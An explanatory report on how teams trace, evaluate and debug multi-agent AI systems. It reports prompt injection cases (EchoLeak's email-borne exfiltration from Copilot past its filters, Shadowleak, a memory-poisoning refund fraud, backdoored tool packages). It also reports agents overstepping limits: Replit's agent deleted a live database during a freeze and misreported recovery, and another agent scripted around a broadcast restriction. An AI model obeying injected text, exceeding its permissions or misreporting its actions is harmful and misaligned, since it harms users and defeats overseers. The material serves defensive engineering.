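# Security training for AI agents: how teams observe, evaluate and debug multi-agent systems in production

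## What a deployed agent system consists of, and how teams watch it

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a payment service, and the software returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. In a multi-agent system, several agents, or several roles filled by the same model, pass tasks and messages to one another. Companies use these systems to write code, triage server faults and deal with customers. Because agents can move money and delete files, the people who run them need to see what an agent did, measure how reliably and safely it works, and find out why it went wrong. Security training for AI agents means teaching staff those skills, not adjusting a model's weights to make it resist attack.

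### Inside the loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a typical case, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some facts about the machine, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the model the whole text again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message with no further tool request. A single question can set off hundreds of tool calls, and those calls may matter much more than the closing message because they changed the files. A run is one execution of the system on one task,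 from request to final result.

A tool call is therefore only text: the name of a tool and values for its arguments, in a format that a program can parse. The model has no direct access to the database or the bank. That helps anyone who wants to watch an agent, since every action has to cross a boundary where software can copy it down or refuse it. (A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands weakens the point, because one call can then do a great many things.)

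Many teams connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose main software development kits had nearly half a billion monthly downloads by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema for its arguments. The application that runs the agent (the host) fetches the list of tools, shows it to the model and forwards the model's calls. Tools are "model-controlled", so the model may call them on its own initiative. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) adds that a human should always be able to deny a call, but "should" in the specification marks a recommendation, not a requirement.

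MCP also affects who holds which records. By design, the full conversation history stays with the host and a server cannot read all of it, as the architecture page of Model Context Protocol explains. A payment company's log of a refund call, for example, will contain the amount and the account but not the email that led to the refund. Before the July version, a server could group the calls of one conversation by a session number. That version dropped sessions, so a server that needs continuity between requests now issues an explicit identifier, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In its post on the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives as one reason for the change that the model can see such identifiers and reason about them. Teams that linked their records by session number need a substitute, and the new version standardizes the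 names of trace identifiers that can follow a call between systems.

The model retains nothing between calls. Everything it needs to take into account must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including its own output. Long runs outgrow the window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter substitute, while other systems drop the oldest messages. Both methods can remove an instruction while the agent is still running. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. One described an agent that had started several thousand sub-agents. Their contexts overflowed, the instructions were lost, and the agents deleted the user's home directory.

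Session state is the information the system holds for one continuing interaction, such as messages, variables and pending steps. Memory is information the system stores so that later sessions or other agents can retrieve it. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Agent Engine Sessions overview* makes the same distinction and describes state as temporary data, relevant only during the current conversation. The difference in lifespan matters for security because a false statement in session state normally disappears when the conversation ends, while one in memory can remain for months until an agent that never saw its origin retrieves it.

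In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents. When one agent hands off a task to another, it passes on only some of its context. The receiver may get a conclusion without the evidence behind it, or the right information in the wrong form. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a policy agent that changes the format of its output. The next agent's call to the refund tool then fails because it lacks a reason code, and the error appears under that agent's name even though the policy agent caused it.

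### Why the same request can produce different runs

Repeating a failed request often doesn't reproduce the failure. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities, so two runs can diverge at any point. Since each output becomes part of the next prompt, a small early difference can lead to a different plan. Conditions outside the model can also change between runs. A search tool may return new pages, another agent may finish sooner, or the memory may have gained an entry. One engineer told Lyu and colleagues that two runs with the same model, harness and version had produced different scores, and that there was no way to know whether chance or a design flaw had caused a failure.

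The company that supplies the model can also update it, and the agent may then plan or use its tools differently even though the team hasn't changed its own code or prompts. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that some teams keep older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades break their workflows. Since the model may have changed, a rerun shows only how the system behaves now, and evidence about an earlier run has to come from records made at the time.

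### A refund that goes to the wrong account

For example, an online shop might run a refund service with an orchestrator, a policy agent that decides whether a refund is due, a payments agent that sends the money, and a customer memory that all three share.

On Monday a fraudster emails a shop in a customer's name. The email asks an ordinary question about delivery, then says that the customer has changed banks and that the shop should pay future refunds into a new account. The orchestrator answers the question and saves the account number to the customer's entry in memory without anyone checking who sent the email. No money moves, and the session ends.

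On Friday the real customer, who has returned a coat, asks for the 240 euros back. A new run starts. The orchestrator hands the case to the policy agent, which finds the return in order and approves it. The orchestrator then hands it to the payments agent, which looks up the payout account in memory and makes this call:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4471",
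                          "amount_eur": 240,
                          "payout_account": "account ending 7731"}}}
```

The payment service reports success, the customer gets a polite confirmation, and the money goes to the fraudster.

Friday's run contains no conventional errors. The refund was due, the amount was right, the agent had permission to pay, and every tool returned a success code. Wang, Pei and colleagues give a similar example from medical scheduling. A patient wants to keep an appointment until a new one is certain, but the agent cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot. The log contains only successful calls. The refund case is harder because a different agent took the damaging step four days earlier, in a different session.

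Five terms for watching agents overlap in everyday use, and the refund helps to separate them.

| Term | Meaning | Question about the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | How well people can work out, from the data a system emits, what it did and why | Which memory entry did the payments agent read, and where did that entry come from? |
| Monitoring | Continuous reading of that data for signs of trouble | Has anything odd happened this week, such as an email changing a payout account? |
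| Evaluation | Measurement of how well and how safely the system performs over many runs | Out of a hundred such emails, how many get a false account into memory? |
| Debugging | The search for the cause of a particular failure | Which step sent the money astray, and does the refund go right once that step changes? |
| Guardrail | A check that can block an input, an output or a tool call before it takes effect | May this payment go ahead, given that the account is new? |

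Teams watch an agent system through its telemetry. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for this telemetry to include structured records of every model call, tool call and change of state, because the final output alone does not explain why an agent acted. The linked records of one run are called a trace.

Monitors and guardrails differ in timing. A rule that reports payments to recently changed accounts is a monitor, but it becomes a guardrail if payments must pass the check before they go through. A line in the prompt such as "never pay into an unverified account" is neither, because nothing enforces it. After their interviews, Lyu and colleagues surveyed 80 people who build coding agents. About four in five thought it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, cutting permissions or requiring a person's approval.

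### Four conditions for catching a failure

A team catches a failure like the refund, and keeps it from happening again, only if four things are true:

1. The system recorded the event.
2. Investigators can join the records across agents and sessions.
3. Something flagged the event in time.
4. The team found the cause and tested the fix.

This claim about how such systems fail can be tested against evidence. In the refund case, teams would need to record Monday's change to the memory and the email behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a log of the full chain of execution, including handoffs and intermediate outputs, as a foundational control. But *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. A log can contain every prompt and reply and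 still omit whether the agent had permission for what it did.

Linking Monday's records to Friday's requires a shared key. The memory entry would work as that key if the system gave it an identifier and logged both the write and the read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends giving a persistent identity to each agent instance, not just each type of agent, so that investigators can distinguish two copies of the same payments agent.

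"In time" means before the harm becomes irreversible, and automated checks are worse at this than their number suggests. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures in one production agent system. Its 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of the incidents, and people looking at the product as a user would found more of the failures than any other method. The paper acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect, because the collection consists of failures that the tests had missed. In the shop, the equivalent is a customer writing a week later to ask where the money is.

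Holding every payment to an account less than thirty days old is a good rule. It would stop the 240 euros from going out, and nobody would have to join any records. But the false entry would remain in memory after the thirty days are up, and the next fraudulent email would work as well as the last. Genuine customers who change banks would also have to wait for their money until someone could tell the two cases apart.

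Wang, Pei and colleagues ran a small experiment on when to intervene. They built 32 tasks that resemble familiar online services, ran each three times, and altered one decision in 72 of the 96 runs, so that the agent might pick the wrong order or skip a policy check. Every order update left an audit record that later corrections could not erase. Without help, the agent finished 25% of the runs both correctly and safely. A repair step that started only after a run had failed produced the correct final result in 99% of cases, but half of all runs still contained an unsafe operation. When a detector could interrupt the run midway, the safe share rose to 87.5%. Adding a step that located the original mistake rescued two more runs, a difference that chance could easily explain.

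The faults were artificial, and the detector caught all 72 with no false alarms, which teams can't expect from live traffic. All the versions shared the same recording, so the experiment doesn't measure what the recording contributed. It does support the emphasis on flagging failures early, because the late repair fixed nearly every order but undid none of the irreversible harm.

### How common these practices are

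Pan and colleagues conducted the broadest study by researchers, interviewing 20 teams and surveying 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 respondents whose systems were live or in pilot, though fewer answered each question. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation, 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules (respondents could pick several). Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected answers) and instead used A/B tests, user feedback and production monitoring.

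Many teams also limit what can go wrong by keeping runs short. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agents take fewer than ten steps before a person intervenes. Fourteen of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models without adjusting the weights, so they have to defend against attacks through the system around the model and the people who run it. The respondents probably come disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common these practices are.

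Newer surveys are smaller or narrower. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI companies from a startup accelerator's network, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, nine relied on a few sample cases inspected by hand, and three had structured test sets with an automated pipeline. Seventeen reported low confidence because they lacked reliable evaluation.

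Lyu and colleagues found that evaluation was more central to the work of teams building coding agents, who increasingly define it early and use it to guide each iteration. Even so, 18 of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether the agent's output was good. Coding is a favourable case because compilers and test suites give quick feedback, and a refund service has nothing comparable. The problem also predates agents. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) cites research on language-model products, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

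Figures on how many teams record their agents come mainly from vendors. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of organisations had some form of observability and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls; among respondents with agents in production, the shares were 94% and 71.5%. LangChain sells tracing software, and its respondents may well be more interested in tracing than most. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* notes that only 52.4% of respondents to the same survey ran offline evaluations, which are tests on a data set with known answers. This fits the researchers' finding that more teams record their agents than test them systematically. Figures on how many can join records across agents and sessions are harder to find. The closest is a broad figure from Deloitte's 2026 survey of companies, cited by Wang, Sun and colleagues, in which 21%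 reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

Teams tend to prioritize correctness over security. They told Pan and colleagues that they secure agents mostly through system design, such as read-only access, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. An engineer told Lyu and colleagues, "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another described a production agent that wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages.

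## The security failures that teams need to catch

When an agent writes scripts for an hour until it gets past a restriction, the log may not show why. An outsider could have hijacked the agent, someone could have set its permissions wrongly, or the model could have ignored a limit unprompted. All three can leave the same sequence of tool calls, but they need different responses. After an attack, the team has to remove whatever the attacker planted and look for other victims. A wrong setting needs correcting once. A model that ignores limits unprompted may do so again in any run, so the team has to restrict its access.

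### Attack, fault or overstep

An attack is harm that an outsider causes on purpose. Attackers usually target agents through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An ordinary fault is a bug, a wrong setting, stale data or a mistake by the model. An overstep is an action that the model takes against its instructions when no attacker is present.

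To tell them apart, investigators can find the first step that went wrong and ask two questions about it, in this order:

1. Did someone with no authority over the agent plant or alter something that it read or loaded before that step, and would the harm have failed to happen without it? If so, it was an attack.
2. If not, did the model's prompt at that moment contain an instruction that ruled the action out? If so, the model overstepped. Otherwise it was an ordinary fault.

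The order of the questions matters because many attacks work by getting the model to break a rule, so a team that began with the second question would classify most hijacked agents as disobedient. Teams can answer both questions without a theory of the model's intent. An out-of-date price on a supplier's website can mislead an agent as badly as a forged one, but it is a fault rather than an attack because nobody planted it.

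The refund that went to a fraudster was an attack, since the money would have reached the customer without Monday's email. When agents deleted a user's home directory, the cause was an ordinary fault in the software around the model. The agents' contexts had overflowed and their instructions had dropped out of the prompt, so the model was not disobeying them.

The test cannot settle some cases. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a chain of agents that defends a company's network. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack, the others accept its alert as authoritative, and together they shut down systems that nobody was threatening. Sotiropoulos gives the cause as "hallucination or injected alert", and the records from the second agent onward would be identical either way. To tell which it was, investigators need the raw traffic that the first agent read. Even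 that may not be enough, because an outsider could have made the traffic look alarming without including anything that resembles an instruction.

Because runs vary by chance, a single rerun without the suspicious traffic would prove little. The team would have to compare many runs that include the traffic with many that don't. Until then, "undetermined" is the right entry in the incident report, and it is safer to keep looking for an attacker.

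### EchoLeak: theft without a click

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. An outsider emails an employee, and nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot then searches the employee's mail and files and retrieves the email alongside internal documents. Text in the email, worded like normal business correspondence, leads Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software fetches that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker.

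Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of web domains that the software could contact. The researchers got past all three. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed on June 11. Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

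The log of such a session would show no errors, only a reasonable question, a successful search, an answer and a request to an approved Microsoft domain. An investigator would need to know which documents the search returned, which of them came from outside the company, and what the answer contained before the software displayed it. The answer on the screen would be little help, because the email included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention the email. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

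In some cases the customer may have no record of the theft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers Shadowleak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a Gmail account. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser history or the company's monitoring of its own devices.

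Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attack combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarizes the design rule Meta derived from it, that an agent working without human approval may have at most two of the three. Fixing one flaw doesn't remove the combination. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another Copilot vulnerability that let attackers extract data by prompt injection, through a crafted link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

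### The Replit deletion: harm without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* recounts that after nine days of work the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent also invented data and wrongly reported that the deletion could not be rolled back. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

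There was no attacker, so the answer to the first question is no. The second depends on whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's prompt when it ran the deletion. If it was, the model overstepped, which is how most people have understood the case. If the software had dropped the instruction while shortening the history, the fault was in the software. The full prompt for that step would settle this, but a chat transcript can't, because it contains what Lemkin typed and not necessarily what the model received.

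The false report about recovery needs similar care. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) more cautiously reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A trace could help by showing whether the agent looked up those options before it answered. Finding that rollback was available and then denying it would be strong evidence of deception, but if the agent never checked, its answer might have been just a confident guess.

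Published records of the incident contain errors. OECD's machine-written entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin got the data back. Teams that learn from incident databases should look for later reports before relying on the first one.

SaaStr says the biggest problem was the agent's direct access to the live database during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* now says that after users publish an app, development changes do not directly modify its live data.

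The same separation would also limit an attacker. Help Net Security reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, drew this lesson from the Replit case in its 2026 review of agent security. The permissions that let an agent do damage on its own are the ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. A team can therefore remove access the agent never needed before the investigation is finished.

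### What the OWASP risks leave in a trace

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including researchers, companies that use agents and security vendors, and also credits expert reviewers from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The ten risks are numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Grouping them by where each one enters the system makes it easier to see which records a team would need.

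| Where it enters | OWASP risks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | Planted text redirects the agent, at once or in a later session |
| Tools | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully or runs unsafe code |
| Identities and permissions | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The agent acts with authority it should not have, or departs from its purpose while its access remains valid |
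| Supply chain | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | The system loads a malicious or altered tool, prompt, plugin or outside agent |
| Messages between agents | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07), Cascading Failures (ASI08) | An agent acts on a forged message, or one agent's error spreads to others |
| Human trust | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) | A person approves something harmful because the agent's output is convincing |

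The Rogue Agents category fits the table least well, because an agent can go wrong for any of the other reasons or for none of them. OWASP puts the Replit deletion in this category, but it would fit equally well under Tool Misuse.

If the system records whole prompts, the trace will contain the text of a hostile email or web page. It often also shows the agent changing course, for example by searching for passwords after being asked to summarize a thread, but it won't show which words caused the change. As Help Net Security explains, the model receives its standing instructions, the user's request and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some as commands and the rest as data. A log that keeps only a link to the page is weaker evidence, because the attacker can edit the page afterwards. If the attacker poisoned the agent's memory, the planted text may be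 in the trace of another session.

**Tools.** The trace of a tool call normally includes the tool's name, the arguments and the result, and all three can look proper when the call is harmful. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a tool that accepts plain-language requests to clean out old items. An attacker gets the agent to treat current records as old, so it deletes them and then emails out a summary along with the data. The agent has permission to make both calls, so someone has to compare the arguments with the records themselves to see the harm. Code execution leaves even less evidence, since the trace may show only a single call to run a script and nothing the script did. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers alter the environment in which commands ran. A harmless command on the approved list could then do something else, and the log would still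 show the harmless command.

**Identities and permissions.** Access records show which account acted and whether the system allowed it, but they may not show which agent was using the account or for whom. An agent that misbehaves produces no failed logins, because its credentials are valid. The useful evidence is an action that doesn't fit the task, which investigators can find only if the trace links each action to the request that started the run.

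**Supply chain.** A compromised component may behave normally for months. Help Net Security reports that the publisher of a package called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that copied data out. An agent using it would have logged the same tool name and successful results before and after the change. The copying happened inside the tool, which the agent's trace doesn't record, so the best evidence is a record of the exact version running at the time. That record may have to be precise to the hour. In March 2026, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, software that many agent frameworks use to reach their models, was available for about three hours and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times.

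The trace of a message between agents usually contains its text and the sender's name. Unless the system authenticates messages, the name doesn't prove who sent it. If a later agent rephrases a false statement, its message may not contain the original wording, in which case a text search won't connect the two messages.

**Human trust.** A log of who approved an action and when can make a failed safeguard look like one that worked. Sotiropoulos describes a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because the assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements. The assistant had relied on a false entry in memory. The log would show that the employee authorized the payment, but not what was on the screen or whether the employee checked anything else. Systems that ask for approval should therefore save exactly what they displayed.

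These expectations all assume that logging works, and sometimes it doesn't. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a since-fixed flaw that reportedly let people use Microsoft 365 Copilot to read files without creating an audit log entry. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log some administrative changes for about four weeks in 2025, including changes to sharing and authentication. Microsoft restored the logging by October 5, but logging for two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and remained so in March 2026. An empty log is weak evidence that nothing happened unless the team has recently checked that such events are logged.

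### What changes with several agents

The first new problem is borrowed authority. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for managing a company's code repositories. During a handoff, the token leaks into the context of an orchestrator that was meant to have few rights. An attacker who can reach only the orchestrator then gets it to make a private repository public. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The repository's log would record a permitted action made with a valid token, so the team would have to examine the handoff to see that the wrong agent had the token.

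Agents also tend to trust one another's messages. Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and the other agents then send it their coordination messages. Encryption and signatures can stop that impersonation, but they don't help when the sender is genuine and has itself been deceived. In a refund service, for example, a forged receipt might deceive the policy agent, which would then send a false statement with a valid signature.

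The third problem is that one error can spread through later steps. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some systems that had a reviewer or quality checker. In two frameworks organized around a central agent, an error planted in that agent reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 10% to 16%.

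Xie and colleagues model the spread much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let *s* be the probability that a given agent relies on the false statement in a given round:

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The product runs over the agents *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one of them passes the error on in a round, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops the error after adopting it. For a system in which all the agents talk to one another, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. An agent that reads messages from three agents that have all adopted the error would have a 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%, chance of adopting it in one round, and then a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it. The model treats the three agents as independent influences, which is a simplification when all three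 repeat the same source.

The experiment was also hard for the agents because they are supposed to believe notices in their own standing instructions. Adopting a notice's statement is also not the same as getting the task wrong. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the final answers instead. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements to answer questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and introduced factual errors in two ways. When every agent that read the shared input saw the error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

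The smaller figure is the better measure of spread, because in the first condition every agent could already see the error. The larger one shows the risk of shared sources, such as a customer memory that every agent in a refund service consults. Using a more capable model didn't prevent the losses. The largest of the three started with the highest accuracy and still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the arrangement. These were question-answering tasks, so the percentages shouldn't be carried over to agents that issue refunds or edit code.

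A central agent can limit errors as well as spread them. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements. By their measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and the system pooled their results, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated the work. They attribute the difference to the central agent checking results before combining them. In their own regression, though, this error factor does not significantly predict how well a system performs, so it is a poor basis for choosing a design. The lower error growth under central coordination is compatible with the finding of Xie and colleagues, since a coordinator can stop a worker's mistake and still pass its own to every worker. For a team that can run only a limited number of checks, the orchestrator's inputs and outputs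 are the obvious place to start.

### Are these the most frequent failures, or the most reported?

Lists of this kind may reflect what researchers and reporters notice more than what goes wrong most often. OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, updated in August 2026, offers some evidence for this. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but OWASP acknowledges that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP replies that teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful cases reach public databases. That is plausible, and EchoLeak is consistent with it, but the same argument could defend almost any risk that experts worry about and nobody observes.

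For that list, OWASP at least compared expert opinion with incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that it collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking, because the project didn't want one unusual year of data to override it. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP (2026), said the two sources agreed most clearly on excessive agency, which means that a system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and it is the risk most relevant to the Replit deletion.

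There is less evidence behind the agentic list. The launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names an example for only six of the ten risks, although TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes the list as built from real incidents, not theory. One of the six examples is EchoLeak, which no attacker is known to have used. The four risks without an example are privilege abuse, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. These include the risks most specific to multi-agent systems, for which the best evidence is still experimental.

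Some kinds of agents and weaknesses also get more attention than others. According to Help Net Security, coding agents make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks and supply most of the new data on attacks. A company that runs customer-service agents can't assume that its risks follow the same pattern. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with weaknesses in what agents take in, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with weaknesses in what they do, such as tool misuse. These percentages don't estimate how often such failures happen.

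The OWASP list is therefore more useful for checking coverage than for setting priorities. A team can go through the ten risks and ask what record each would leave in its own system. To set priorities, it needs data on its own incidents, including ordinary faults, and an estimate of how much harm each type of failure would do. In OWASP's 2026 data, misinformation, which includes plain errors by the model, was among the most common problems by number of incidents, but it placed seventh in the final ranking.

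## Traces: what to record, how to link it and how to protect it

A team needs to know what its tracing software records to work out what evidence each OWASP risk would leave. The basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Each span has its own identifier, the identifier of the span that started it (its parent) and a trace identifier shared by every span in the run. Software can rebuild the run as a tree from these identifiers alone.

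### Friday's refund, span by span

The run that sent 240 euros to the fraudster might produce the 15 spans below. The figures are illustrative, and real identifiers are long strings of digits and letters. The operation names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats and software for telemetry.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Seconds | Tokens in / out | Content |
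|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_workflow` refund service | 0.0–14.6 | | Customer asks for a refund on order 4471 |
| 2 | 1 | `invoke_agent` orchestrator | 0.1–14.5 | | |
| 3 | 2 | `chat` | 0.1–1.6 | 1,900 / 40 | Hand the case to the policy agent |
| 4 | 2 | `invoke_agent` policy | 1.7–5.4 | | |
| 5 | 4 | `chat` | 1.7–2.8 | 1,100 / 35 | Look up the return |
| 6 | 4 | `execute_tool` get_return | 2.8–3.0 | | Coat received, 240 euros due |
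| 7 | 4 | `chat` | 3.1–5.3 | 1,300 / 80 | Refund approved |
| 8 | 2 | `chat` | 5.5–6.9 | 2,020 / 45 | Hand the case to the payments agent |
| 9 | 2 | `invoke_agent` payments | 7.0–12.3 | | |
| 10 | 9 | `chat` | 7.0–8.1 | 900 / 30 | Look up the payout account |
| 11 | 9 | `execute_tool` read_memory | 8.1–8.2 | | Account ending 7731 |
| 12 | 9 | `chat` | 8.3–9.6 | 980 / 50 | Pay 240 euros to the account ending 7731 |
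| 13 | 9 | `execute_tool` issue_refund | 9.6–10.9 | | Arguments: order 4471, 240 euros, account ending 7731. Result: success |
| 14 | 9 | `chat` | 11.0–12.2 | 1,060 / 25 | Payment made |
| 15 | 2 | `chat` | 12.4–14.4 | 2,100 / 90 | Confirmation to the customer |

Without the last column, the trace shows three agents, eight model calls, three successful tool calls and a memory lookup shortly before a payment. A correct refund would look the same. The only evidence of fraud is the account number, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default.

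The parent identifiers in the tree show which operation started another, but not which text influenced it. Spans 11 and 12 are siblings, both started by the payments agent, but the model copied the account number in span 12 from the result of span 11. Investigators can see that only by comparing the spans' contents. Monday's email is in a different trace, and only the memory entry's identifier links the two traces.

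### Carrying the identifiers from one agent to the next

While all the agents run in one process, the tracing library keeps track of the current span and makes it the parent of the next one. When a request leaves the process, the identifiers have to travel with it. The web standards body W3C has standardized a format for this, called Trace Context. If the payments agent reaches the payment service through MCP, the refund call needs one extra field:

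```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order_id": "4471",
                          "amount_eur": 240,
                          "payout_account": "account ending 7731"},
            "_meta": {"traceparent":
              "00-4471c0a7e5d24b6f9a31e08d7b52f6c9-13d0b6a2f94e7c58-01"}}}
```

The `traceparent` value has four parts: a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span (here span 13) and a flag showing whether the sender is keeping this trace. The payment service records its own span under the same trace identifier, with span 13 as the parent. If it calls a bank, it sends the same trace identifier but, as http.dev explains, replaces the span identifier with its own.

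The July version of MCP fixes the names of these fields, so a trace that starts in the host can follow a tool call through the server to whatever the server calls. According to the MCP project, the result should appear as a single tree. The design note on the change warns that traces would break if some developers wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and others wrote `traceparent`, because the receiving software would look for a field that wasn't there.

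Even when a name is standard, the software on both sides may not use it. Strands Agents' *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, the documentation of one agent framework, describes how the framework adds the trace context to outgoing tool calls. To read the context on the server side, the framework has to patch private parts of the MCP package, which works only for servers in the same process and with version 1 of the package. Version 2 passes the context on natively. A team that relies on this patch should retest its trace links after each upgrade.

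Message queues need a different arrangement. Suppose the policy agent puts approved refunds in a queue and the payments agent collects 40 of them at midnight. A span can have only one parent, so the payments agent's span can't be the child of all 40 approvals. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for messaging spans* has the sender attach its trace and span identifiers, called a "creation context", to each message. The receiver then records a link to each context. A link connects two spans without making either the parent of the other, and it can join separate traces.

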